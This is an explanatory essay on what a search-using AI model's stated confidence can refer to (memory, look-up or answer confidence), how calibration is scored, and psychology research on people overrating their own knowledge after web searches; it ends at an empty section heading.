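# What a tool-using AI's stated uncertainty should be about

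## Background: language models with search, and how confidence is stated and scored

Many AI assistants can search the web before they answer, and some attach a probability to the answer. Suppose a user asks one of them who chairs a national chess federation, and it replies, "Probably A, 60%." The 60% could refer to at least three different quantities.

If an assistant says it is 60% confident that A chairs the federation, the figure could be any of three quantities. Memory confidence is the probability that a name the underlying model recalls from training is right. Look-up confidence is the probability that the assistant would find the right name if it searched, whether or not that name was A. Answer confidence is the probability that A chairs the federation given everything the assistant has in front of it when it replies, including any pages it has already fetched.

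The user can't tell from the reply which of these readings is right, and a sensible user would react differently to each. If the 60% describes memory, they would tell the assistant to search. If it is a forecast about searching, either the web covers the federation poorly or the assistant searches badly, and a phone call may work better. If the assistant has already read two newspaper reports that disagree, one more quick search may not reduce its doubt.

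### What the model holds and what it fetches

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the program's numerical parameters, or weights, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Many facts in that text can then be recovered from the model. For example, after "The capital of France is", a trained model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can answer from its weights alone, without documents or tools. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that this knowledge stops changing when training ends. It can be incomplete, wrong or out of date.

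Developers usually publish a cutoff date for the training text. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, for a model the company released on September 1, 2026, lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and dependable. Both fall in June 2026 for this model, but the two dates can differ, and even a single date can mislead. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and Weller, 2024) estimated the effective cutoff for each source by testing models against successive versions of the same material. The effective dates were often far from the reported ones, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A model might therefore have processed a thousand pages that name A as chair of the federation and only a handful, from the last months before the cutoff, that name a successor.

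Retrieval works around the cutoff by fetching outside text and placing it in the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named this technique retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors, lists of numbers that allow texts to be compared quickly, and picks the few passages that best match the question. A language model then writes the answer from the question and those passages.

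One test by Lewis and colleagues is close to the question about the chess federation. They listed 82 posts held by world leaders that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, giving it a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other without changing its weights. When the copy matched the date in question, the system named the right leader about 70% of the time. With the wrong copy, it was right 12% of the time for one mismatch and 4% for the other.

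In that design, an engineer decides in advance that the system retrieves once before every answer, so it cannot recover from a bad first query. A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes some reasoning about what information is missing, then a query. A search engine returns passages, which are added to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the material as sufficient and writes its answer.

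According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude models search when a question concerns organisations or people whose details might have changed, and answer directly when it concerns established facts. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches. Asking who chairs a federation should therefore prompt a search. But the model decides whether to search, so an answer such as "Probably A, 60%" may rest on several pages, one, or none.

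### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. Verbalized confidence is a probability, or a phrase such as "probably", that the model states in its output. It takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, including those whose internals are hidden. Its weakness is that the model generates the estimate as text, like the rest of its reply. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such figures can match accuracy on average without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular question. The wording of the request also affects the figures.

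Someone who can see the model's token probabilities can also calculate a confidence score from them. If the model gave 0.7 to the first token of a two-token name and 0.95 to the second, it gave about 0.67 to the whole name. As Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, longer answers score lower because they multiply more factors, so researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, here about 0.82. Both numbers measure how likely the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. As answers to "Who is the chair?", "A" and "The chair is A" make the same claim with different probabilities. And after the model writes a wrong first name, the surname that goes with it may be nearly certain.

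Two variants are meant to measure confidence in the claim itself more directly. One shows the model the question and its own proposed answer, then reads off the probability of the token "True". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the other, which averages the ten possible digits for the first decimal place of a stated confidence, weighted by the probability the model gives each. A model split evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 then gets 0.6, whereas ordinary output would show one or the other.

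Measuring agreement among repeated samples needs no special access to the model. The researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, groups the answers by meaning and takes the share of the largest group as the confidence score. If six of the ten answers name A, the score is 60%. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and a search agent's answers may also vary because its searches returned different pages. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes in its review of these methods that agreement does not guarantee correctness. For example, a model whose training text all dates from A's time in office could well name A all ten times, even after A has left office.

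The remaining method is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) and returns a probability that the answer is right. Researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong. A probe needs access to the model's internals but adds very little computation, and it can estimate this probability partway through the model's reasoning, before any answer exists, as in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). If the training answers came from the weights alone, the probe estimates how likely the model is to be right from memory, whereas if they came after a search, it estimates how likely the model is to be right with search.

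Timing matters in the same way for the other methods. A researcher can ask for a percentage, read token probabilities or draw samples before or after pages enter the model's input, and the two figures for the same question may differ widely.

### Scoring the figures

A speaker is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often their answers are right. For example, 60% of the answers they give at 60% confidence should be correct. If c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then calibration means that Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the speaker uses. Calibration can only be checked over many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong (A either chairs the federation or does not).

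Here are ten invented answers, five of them at 90% and five at 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40 |

The speaker is overconfident at both levels. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Real tests involve many different confidence levels, so evaluators often divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal.

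ECE depends on where the bins fall. Suppose another speaker gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and ten at 50%, of which 60% are right. With separate bins, the ECE is 0.10. With one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which of two methods scores better. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. Five answers can be 80% or 100% right but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated speaker would show a gap of at least 0.10 in the table's upper row.

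The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (1/n) Σ (c − Y)². Lower is better. The ten answers score (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225. On average, a speaker scores best by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be correct has an expected score of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.33 if they say 90%.

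A different speaker who gives the same ten answers and says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because six of the ten are right. But the stated confidence doesn't help a listener pick out which answers to check. It lacks resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Unlike ECE, the Brier score takes resolution into account, so this speaker scores 0.24, worse than the overconfident speaker's 0.225.

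Murphy's (1973) decomposition of the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues use, explains the difference. The score equals a base-rate term, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution. The base-rate term depends only on the share of right answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both speakers. The overconfident speaker's penalty is 0.025, the average of 0.1² and 0.2². That speaker's credit is 0.2² = 0.04, because the accuracies of 80% and 40% each differ from the overall 60% by 0.2. The penalty and credit are both zero for the constant speaker.

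AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the separation alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carried higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none, so the constant speaker gets 0.5. The ten answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and has the lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

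Changing every 90% to 80% and every 60% to 40% would reduce the overconfident speaker's ECE to zero without changing the AUROC, since the order of the answers stays the same. Anyone with a batch of graded answers can make this kind of correction. Resolution is harder to improve because that requires information about which answers are doubtful.

All of these scores are computed from a list of right and wrong answers, and an assistant with search can produce more than one such list. Tang and colleagues suggest comparing the answers a model writes with no documents to those it writes from retrieved text, to separate what the model already held from what the documents supplied. Suppose the assistant gets four of ten questions right from memory and six right after searching, and states 60% confidence each time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated for the answers after searching, but twenty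 percentage points too high for the answers from memory.

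## Three things a confidence figure can report

Two people can correctly assign different probabilities to the same event if they have different information. The logician Janina Hosiasson made this point in 1931 with a playing card lying face down, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone who knows only that the card came from a full pack should put the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) at 3/13. Someone who also sees a mark on its back, and knows that one in five marked cards is a court card, should put it at 1/5.

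An assistant is in the same position before and after a search. Let M stand for what the model has before it searches, which is its weights and the user's question. Let e stand for whatever the search returns, which may be one page, several pages or nothing useful. Then:

- Memory confidence is P(a | M), where a is the likeliest answer given the weights alone.
- Look-up confidence is Σ P(e | M) × P(aₑ | M, e), summed over everything the search might return, where aₑ is the answer the model would give after reading e.
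- Answer confidence is P(a | M, e), where a is the answer the model gives and e is what its search did return.

When memory confidence and answer confidence concern the same claim, such as "A chairs the federation", they differ only in the information used. Look-up confidence uses no more information than memory confidence, because the assistant estimates it before searching, but it isn't about any particular name. If the assistant has fetched nothing and the user has supplied no documents, answer confidence is the same as memory confidence.

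### The chess federation in numbers

Suppose the chair must be either A or B, and the model's weights assign a probability of 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. A search turns up a relevant page 80% of the time, whoever the chair is. Such a page names the real chair 95% of the time and the other person 5%. These are the average results over 1,000 such questions.

| Search result | Questions | A is the chair | B is the chair | Probability of A afterwards | Best answer | Answer confidence |
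| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page naming A | 472 | 456 | 16 | 0.97 | A | 0.97 |
| Page naming B | 328 | 24 | 304 | 0.07 | B | 0.93 |
| No relevant page | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.60 | A | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0.60 on average | | 0.88 on average |

The 456 in the top row is 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95, the cases where A is the chair and a page correctly says so. The 16 is 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.05, where B is the chair and the page is wrong. So a page naming A makes A's probability 456/472, or about 0.97. A page naming B makes B's probability 304/328, or about 0.93, which is slightly lower because the page contradicts the model's memory.

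Look-up confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. If the search finds a page, the assistant gives the name on it and is right 95% of the time. If not, it falls back on A and is right 60% of the time.

An unsuccessful search leaves A's probability at 0.60 only because a search is equally likely to find a page whoever the chair is. Suppose that if B were the chair, the appointment would be recent and a search would find a page only half the time. Finding nothing would then count against A, because it would happen in 120 cases where A is the chair and 200 where B is. A's probability would fall to 0.375, and B would become the best answer.

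### What further searching could and could not settle

Residual uncertainty is the doubt that would remain after the assistant had made every look-up available to it. If the search in the example were the only one available, the assistant should expect to be wrong 12% of the time. Eight percentage points come from searches that find nothing, and four come from pages that name the wrong person.

More queries would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. If the assistant stopped at the first relevant page, and a second query had its own 80% chance of finding one, look-up confidence would rise from 0.88 to about 0.94. Further queries would bring it closer to 0.95 but never above it. To exceed 0.95, the assistant would have to compare pages whose errors are at least partly independent. Comparing pages that all copied the same out-of-date list would not help.

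"Uncertainty about the world" can mean the doubt that remains on present evidence or the doubt that no available evidence would remove. An assistant might be 60% confident that A is the chair today and 60% confident that A will win next year's election. A search would probably settle most of the doubt about who is chair now, but might do little to improve the forecast.

Entropy quantifies this difference by measuring uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The assistant's uncertainty about the chair is 0.97 bits before the search and 0.42 bits on average afterwards, so the search should remove about 0.55 bits. This expected reduction is the mutual information between the search result and the answer. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) uses mutual information to set a limit on how well anyone can forecast from a declared set of information.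 Adding a source to that set raises the limit only if the source carries further information about the outcome.

Machine-learning researchers usually make a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the task. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way to separate the two by comparing many possible settings of a model's parameters. Disagreement among the settings counts as epistemic, and the average uncertainty within each setting as aleatoric. A deployed language model has only one setting. If a researcher treats that setting as the only possible one, disagreement is zero by construction, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric and looks irreducible. This would include all 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the chair, although one search can remove more than half of them.

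Search also makes it harder to separate uncertainty that can be reduced from uncertainty that can't. Lin and colleagues point out that an unreliable tool's output is noise to the agent at that moment, yet the agent can sometimes reduce the noise by repeating the query or checking another source. An agent that reports residual uncertainty therefore needs to say which look-ups the figure allows for. One web search leaves a 12% chance of error here, but a phone call to the federation might leave almost none.

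Somebody already holds the post in the federation, so none of these numbers measures a chance that exists there. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, makes the same point about weather forecasts. He argues that a forecaster's probability is usually better understood as an estimate of whether it will rain, given what the forecaster knows at the time, than as an estimate of some underlying "true" probability of rain.

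### Why the prospect of searching does not support A

Before it searches, the assistant can be 88% confident of soon having the right name. It should still be only 60% confident in A.

The reason is a short piece of probability theory. The probability of A is the sum, over all possible search results, of the probability of getting that result with A true:

P(A) = Σ P(A, e) = Σ P(e) × P(A | e)

The right-hand side is the average of the assistant's possible later credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities) in A, weighted by how likely each is. In the example it is 0.472 × 0.966 + 0.328 × 0.073 + 0.200 × 0.600 = 0.60. There is a 47% chance that A's probability will rise by about 37 percentage points and a 33% chance that it will fall by about 53, and these changes cancel exactly when weighted by their chances.

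Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it "conservation of expected evidence" in his essay of that name, and infers that merely expecting to see evidence should not change anyone's mind. If the assistant expects searching to make it, on average, more confident in A, it should already be more confident in A.

Saying "A, 88%" before the search is therefore a mistake, because 304 of the 880 right answers in the table are "B". Searching raises accuracy by 28 percentage points because the assistant changes a wrong A to a right B 304 times, and a right A to a wrong B only 24 times. That improvement doesn't make A more likely to be the chair. Stating 88% for A also worsens the assistant's expected Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.32. The mistake is easy to make because the assistant has good reason to think it will soon know the answer, and A is the only name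 it has so far.

This result is closely related to the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed as a rule for rational belief. As Briggs roughly states it in *Distorted Reflection*, a person's present credence in a claim should equal the credence they expect to have later. The equation above is a theorem about someone who updates correctly on what they learn, whereas Reflection is a demand on people's opinions about their own future opinions and has well-known apparent counterexamples. Van Fraassen (1995) replies to a group of them modelled on Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement and so should not have adopted beforehand the beliefs he expected to have while hearing it.

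A search agent can be in a similar position. Suppose old pages are common, so that when B is the chair, a relevant page names A 30% of the time instead of 5%. The agent knows this now, but once it starts reading it will ignore the problem and treat every page as 95% reliable. Its average later credence in A will then be about 0.67. It should still stay at 0.60 now and plan to discount what it reads, because a page naming A will leave it 97% confident when the right figure is 83%.

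Evaluators can use this as a check if they follow the same claim throughout. Across many questions, the average probability of the answers first recalled from memory should be the same before and after searching. If it consistently rises or falls, at least one of the two sets of reports is wrong. But the average confidence in the final answers can properly rise, here from 0.60 to 0.88, because the assistant can change its answer.

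### Why a free search helps on average

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. His example was a bet on a horse named Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, it isn't obvious why the second is a better guide to betting.

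I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that a rational person who can make a free observation before choosing never does worse, in expectation, by making it. Torsell shows that the idea had several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by L. J. Savage.

The proof is short. Let P(a, e) be the probability that the search returns e and a is the right answer. Without searching, the assistant must choose one answer to cover every case, so its best chance of being right is

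maxₐ Σₑ P(a, e).

If it searches first, it can choose the best answer for each result separately, which gives

Σₑ maxₐ P(a, e).

For each result e, the best answer does at least as well as any fixed answer, so the second expression, summed over all the results, can't be smaller than the first. In the example, answering A throughout gives 0.456 + 0.024 + 0.120 = 0.60, and choosing the best answer for each result gives 0.456 + 0.304 + 0.120 = 0.88. The same argument works if right and wrong answers have different values, since each probability can be multiplied by what is at stake. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state does at least as well overall as one that picks a single regime for the whole country.

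Searching strictly improves expected accuracy unless the same answer would be best whatever the search returned. Suppose the model, from memory, gave A a probability of 0.97. A page naming B would lower that to 0.63, so A would still be the best answer. The search could not improve the assistant's accuracy, but it would improve its confidence figures. Its confidence in A would be near 1 after a page naming A and 0.63 after a page naming B, and the expected Brier score would fall from about 0.029 to 0.021.

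That case also shows that searching can lower accuracy if the assistant uses the evidence badly. If it copied the name from any page it found, it would be right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 95.4% of the time, which is worse than the 97% it would get from memory. Good's proof assumes that the searcher updates correctly on the result and then chooses the best option. A system that always defers to its search results loses accuracy whenever its memory is more reliable than the page.

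The proof needs other conditions too. Schwarz remarks in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that its conclusion is plainly false without any restrictions. Making the observation must not take money or time, or mean missing other opportunities. It also must not affect the facts that decide whether the choice succeeds. For example, a search that alerted a rival bidder might ruin the deal the user was asking about.

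The possible results must also be mutually exclusive, so that exactly one occurs and the observer learns which. Ahmed and Salow give an example in which this seems to fail. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a glance can locate the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the glance supports "even" when the truth is "odd", and the reverse when the truth is "even". Someone choosing between bets on odd and even would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of the observer's evidence is disputed. The problem seems less serious for a search agent, because the retrieved text appears word for word in the model's input. The agent seems more likely to misjudge how reliable the text is.

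Sometimes the text is unclear, as when a name in a blurred scan might be A's or B's. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's argument to such cases, where a person updates on information without becoming certain of it. An unreliable page is a different case, since an assistant can be certain that the page names A while giving only a 97% probability that A is the chair.

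Good's theorem is about expected results, so the search can still turn a right answer into a wrong one, as it does in 24 of the 1,000 cases. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a speaker has a duty to look things up when searching takes effort.

Good's argument does apply to evidence the assistant already has. He treated consulting one's own records as another observation, worth making if it takes almost no effort. Once a page is in the model's input, the assistant should take it into account when stating its confidence. If it reported only its confidence from memory, it would be ignoring information it already has.

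### Two calibrated assistants

Calibration doesn't show which information a confidence figure should use. An assistant that says "A, 60%" for all 1,000 questions in the table, without searching, is right 600 times, so it is perfectly calibrated. A second assistant searches first, then gives A a probability of 0.97 on 472 questions, 0.07 on 328 and 0.60 on 200. Within each group, A is the chair at the stated rate, up to rounding, so the second assistant is perfectly calibrated too.

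The Brier score does separate the two assistants. For the claim that A is the chair, the first assistant's expected score is 0.24 and the second's is about 0.086. In Murphy's decomposition, both have a base-rate term of 0.24 and no penalty for miscalibration. The whole difference comes from resolution, which lowers the second assistant's score by 0.472 × 0.366² + 0.328 × 0.527², or about 0.154.

The breakdown would be different if a tester graded the answers each assistant gives, as most benchmarks do. The total would still be 0.086, because with only two candidates, saying B at 0.93 gets the same score as saying A at 0.07. But 88% of the second assistant's answers are right, so the base-rate term is 0.88 × 0.12, about 0.106, and the resolution term subtracted from it is only 0.020. Most of the benefit of searching now appears as higher accuracy, so a tester who looked only at how well confidence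 separates right from wrong answers would miss it.

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) gives a more general way to compare calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone could reproduce B's forecasts from A's, using at most some added randomness, and the results would still be calibrated. Anyone could turn the second assistant's reports into the first's by replacing every figure with 0.60, but doing the reverse would require knowing what the searches found. The least refined calibrated forecaster always gives the overall rate, and the most refined gives only 0 or 1 and is always right.

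DeGroot and Fienberg also show that any score that rewards honest probabilities as the Brier score does (a strictly proper score) splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement. Under any such score, a more refined forecaster always does better among those who are calibrated. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) similarly shows that a forecaster who makes ideal use of a larger body of information gets a better expected score, unless the extra information leaves the forecasts unchanged.

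Foster and Hart (2022) go further and argue that calibration is no test of expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error as small as they like. They recommend the Brier score instead. For an assistant that can search, low calibration error is still useful because it lets a listener take the figures at face value, but it doesn't show whether the assistant searched.

Evaluators can also make a calibrated assistant look miscalibrated by selecting its reports using information it didn't have when it made them. Suppose they collect reports of "A, 60%" made before searching, but keep only the questions for which a later search returned a page naming A. A turns out to be the chair in 97% of them, so the assistant looks badly underconfident. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, expects to be calibrated in the long run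 on any set of days chosen using only information available when each forecast was made. The proof doesn't cover sets chosen using anything learned later.

Under Dawid's theorem, a perfectly coherent forecaster must rule out being miscalibrated. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. The theorem concerns forecasters' beliefs about themselves, so only measurement can show whether a particular assistant is calibrated, before or after it searches.

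### The decision each figure serves

Suppose a chess club wants to engrave the chair's name on a trophy. The right name is worth 1 to the club and a wrong one is worth −19, so engraving makes sense only if the name is more than 95% likely to be right. A name from memory alone is 60% likely to be right, so the club should leave the trophy blank. It should also refuse to engrave whatever name the assistant returns, because at an 88% chance of being right the expected value is 0.88 − 0.12 × 19 = −1.40.

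The search is still worth making. If it returns a page naming A, answer confidence is 0.97 and the club should engrave. If the page names B, answer confidence is 0.93, which is too low, and the club should wait. Engraving only in the first case has an expected value of 0.456 − 0.016 × 19, or about 0.15, compared with zero for never engraving. To make that choice, the club needs to know whether answer confidence is 0.97 or 0.93, and the assistant can report that only after it has searched.

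The first row of the table below assumes that the user wants only the right name and will use whatever answer comes back. The last row assumes that a second query has the same chances as the first. The figures for the phone call are invented.

| Decision | Figure needed | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to search | Look-up confidence minus memory confidence, weighed against the cost of searching | 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28 |
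| Whether to delegate the question to the assistant | Look-up confidence, compared with the alternatives | 0.88, against perhaps 0.99 for a ten-minute phone call |
| Whether to act on the answer | Answer confidence, compared with the level the stakes require | 0.97, 0.93 or 0.60, depending on what the search returned |
| Whether to keep looking | Present doubt, compared with the residual uncertainty after further look-ups | After one failed search, 0.40 now against 0.12 after a second query |

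## People who search the Internet overrate their own knowledge

People have memory confidence and answer confidence too. Suppose the secretary of a chess club has just read online that B chairs the national federation. The secretary's answer confidence is how likely they think it is that B is the chair, and their memory confidence is how likely they think they would have been to name the chair without looking. Psychologists have found signs that after searching, people tend to overrate what they could have answered unaided and are often too sure of the answers they found. One error can occur without the other, since the secretary may know that they had no idea who the chair was and still put too much trust in an out-of-date page.

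### Remembering who knows

In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people who spend a lot of time together share the work of remembering, which he called transactive memory. Ward (2013) explains in *One with the Cloud*, a dissertation Wegner supervised, that each member of a couple or team takes charge of certain subjects, and the others need only remember whom to ask. For example, someone whose friend understands cars can get a radiator fixed without learning about radiators.

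Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel tested the idea in 1985 on couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their partners and others with somebody new, and each pair had to remember a list of trivial information. The established couples remembered more. The two partners also remembered mostly different items, which suggests that each had left part of the list to the other.

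Ward argues that when people use the web in place of a knowledgeable friend, they easily lose sight of its contribution. Asking a friend means finding them and waiting while they think, and using a library means going there and searching the shelves. The effort makes it obvious that the answer came from elsewhere. But a search engine returns results in a fraction of a second, often before the person has finished trying to remember.

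Someone trying to remember a name may have a feeling of knowing, a sense that they know it but haven't yet recalled it. (This differs from a feeling of findability, which concerns how easily a search would turn up the answer.) The feeling of knowing can be wrong, and someone who keeps thinking may find that the name never comes. Someone who searches instead will see the name, recognise it, and may conclude that they knew it all along. But people can recognise many things they could never have recalled, and by searching they lose the chance to find out whether they could have recalled this name.

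### Looking up one topic and feeling able to explain another

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on this confusion, published as *Searching for Explanations*. In Experiment 1a, 202 people recruited online considered questions such as how a zipper works. Only one group looked for explanations on the Internet. Everyone then rated, on a 7-point scale, how well they could explain the answers to questions on unrelated topics, such as American history. The searchers gave themselves 3.61 on average and the others 3.07. That difference is about half the standard deviation of the ratings (d = 0.50), which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. The information the searchers had found can't justify their higher ratings, because it was unrelated to the topics they rated.

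Most of the gap between the two groups came from an increase in the searchers' ratings of their own knowledge. Experiment 1b collected ratings beforehand as well, and both groups started at 3.21. The searchers then rose to 3.63, while the group without the Internet slipped to 3.15. The earlier ratings were needed because the gap might instead have come from people who couldn't search learning how little they knew. People tend to think they understand zippers and flush toilets until they try to explain them, and then their ratings fall. Levy (2023) reviews the evidence for this "illusion of explanatory depth" in *Too humble for words*.

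Searchers may also spend longer on the task and read better explanations, and either could make them feel well informed. Experiment 1c controlled for time and content, and the comparison group received the same explanations without searching for them. The searchers still rated their own knowledge higher.

Experiments 2a and 2b tested whether searchers rated their knowledge higher because they were counting anything they could look up. If so, the higher rating would be a reasonable report of look-up confidence rather than a mistake about memory. In one experiment, participants chose from a set of brain scans the level of activity that would match their own brain while they explained the answers. In the other, participants were told explicitly that the question was about explaining without outside sources. The searchers rated themselves higher in both.

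In Experiments 4a to 4c, people rated their own knowledge higher after searching the Internet, even when the searches turned up little or nothing useful. Fisher concludes that the act of searching produces the effect, regardless of what people learn from it.

Lew and Flanagin (2024) point out in *The Influence of Feeling-of-Knowing on Metacognitive Processes in the Digital Media Environment* that Fisher and colleagues told participants to search to "confirm the details". Fisher and colleagues worded the instruction this way so that people would already have some sense of the answer, which is when a feeling of knowing is likely. The results may not apply to someone who looks up a subject they have never heard of.

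The experiments also never required participants to produce the explanations they said they could give. The results therefore show that searching raises people's ratings, but not how far those ratings exceed what participants could explain.

### Predictions that a quiz could check

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments, which Sanchez (2022) goes through in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*. Ward asked participants for predicted scores as well as ratings. In the first experiment, participants answered ten general-knowledge questions either with Google or on their own. Those who used Google got more right and afterwards rated their own memories more highly.

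In the third experiment, participants took a quiz with or without Google, saw the correct answers, and predicted their scores on a second quiz, to be taken without Google. People who had used Google on the first quiz predicted higher scores than the others but did no better on the second. A predicted score is in effect an average of memory confidence over the coming questions, so this is direct evidence that searching can raise memory confidence without raising accuracy.

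The fourth experiment suggests that a good score may be enough to improve people's opinion of themselves. Ward told some of the people who had worked without Google that they had answered eight out of ten questions correctly. Those who believed it were about as confident in their memories as the Google users. So the Google users may just have failed to discount their scores for the help they had.

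People also lose track of where individual answers came from, so this can't be the full explanation. In the eighth experiment, participants answered 50 questions from memory, with Google, or with a direct link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They later saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the Internet. Unlike a rating of one's own memory, each of these judgements is either right or wrong. Google users made more mistakes than Wikipedia users and more often credited their own memory for answers they had found online.

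### Speed, familiarity and committing to an answer

Ward also found two ways to reduce the effect. When participants had to write down an answer before using Google, they rated their abilities lower and predicted lower scores than ordinary Google users. When Google's results took 25 seconds to appear, people were no more confident than those who hadn't used Google.

Both changes give people a chance to notice that they don't know the answer. But a slow search is also less smooth and makes the search engine easier to notice. Flanagin and Lew (2022) tried to separate some of these possibilities in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*. They gave 178 people 15 questions of medium difficulty. Some searched at once, others had to think about each question for six seconds before searching, and the rest answered all 15 questions from memory, guessing if necessary, before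 looking up the answers.

Thinking for six seconds did not change the scores people predicted for a future quiz without a search engine. Committing to answers first lowered those predictions and people's ratings of their own intelligence, and it made the questions seem harder. A longer pause might have worked, since six seconds is much shorter than Ward's delay, but the result suggests that people benefit from seeing their blanks and wrong guesses.

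Several studies suggest that people mistake the speed of a search for a sign of their own knowledge. Flanagin and Lew cite Stone and Storm (2021), who found that people who searched faster expected higher scores on a later test of what they had looked up. Hamilton and Qi (2023), in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, link fast, easy retrieval to greater confidence in one's own knowledge. They are referring to features such as Google's Featured Snippets, which let users read an answer on the results page without opening another page.

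People who search the Internet for explanations rate their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated this finding across four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. Two of the experiments ruled out the pictures on web pages as the cause. In the last experiment, some participants saw a list of search results with short previews and then read the explanations, without searching themselves. They were as confident as the people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that a glance at the preview may make the full text seem familiar a moment later, and that readers may mistake this familiarity for knowledge.

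This suggests that people don't have to type a query for the effect to appear. However, previews of relevant text can't easily explain why ratings rose in Fisher's experiments even when searches found nothing useful. The effect may have more than one cause.

Ward's explanation relies on the feeling of knowing, and the seventh experiment tested that explanation by varying the difficulty of the questions. Using Google raised people's ratings of their own abilities for questions of medium difficulty but not for easy ones. For hard questions, it raised only their predictions about a future quiz. Ward's team suggests that people can usually tell whether they know the answer to an easy or a hard question, and are less sure about those in between, as Reynolds (2021) reports in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*.

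Lew and Flanagin object that this equates the feeling of knowing with knowledge. A person who can't answer an easy question may have the strongest feeling of knowing ("I should know this!"). They measured the feeling directly by asking 268 people how likely each missing answer was to come to them with more thought. People whose feelings of knowing were mostly strong expected to get 72% on a similar quiz without a search engine, against 52% for those whose feelings were mostly weak. But the researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random, and nobody took the second quiz, so the people with strong feelings may have been right to expect a better score.

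### Null results and weak measures

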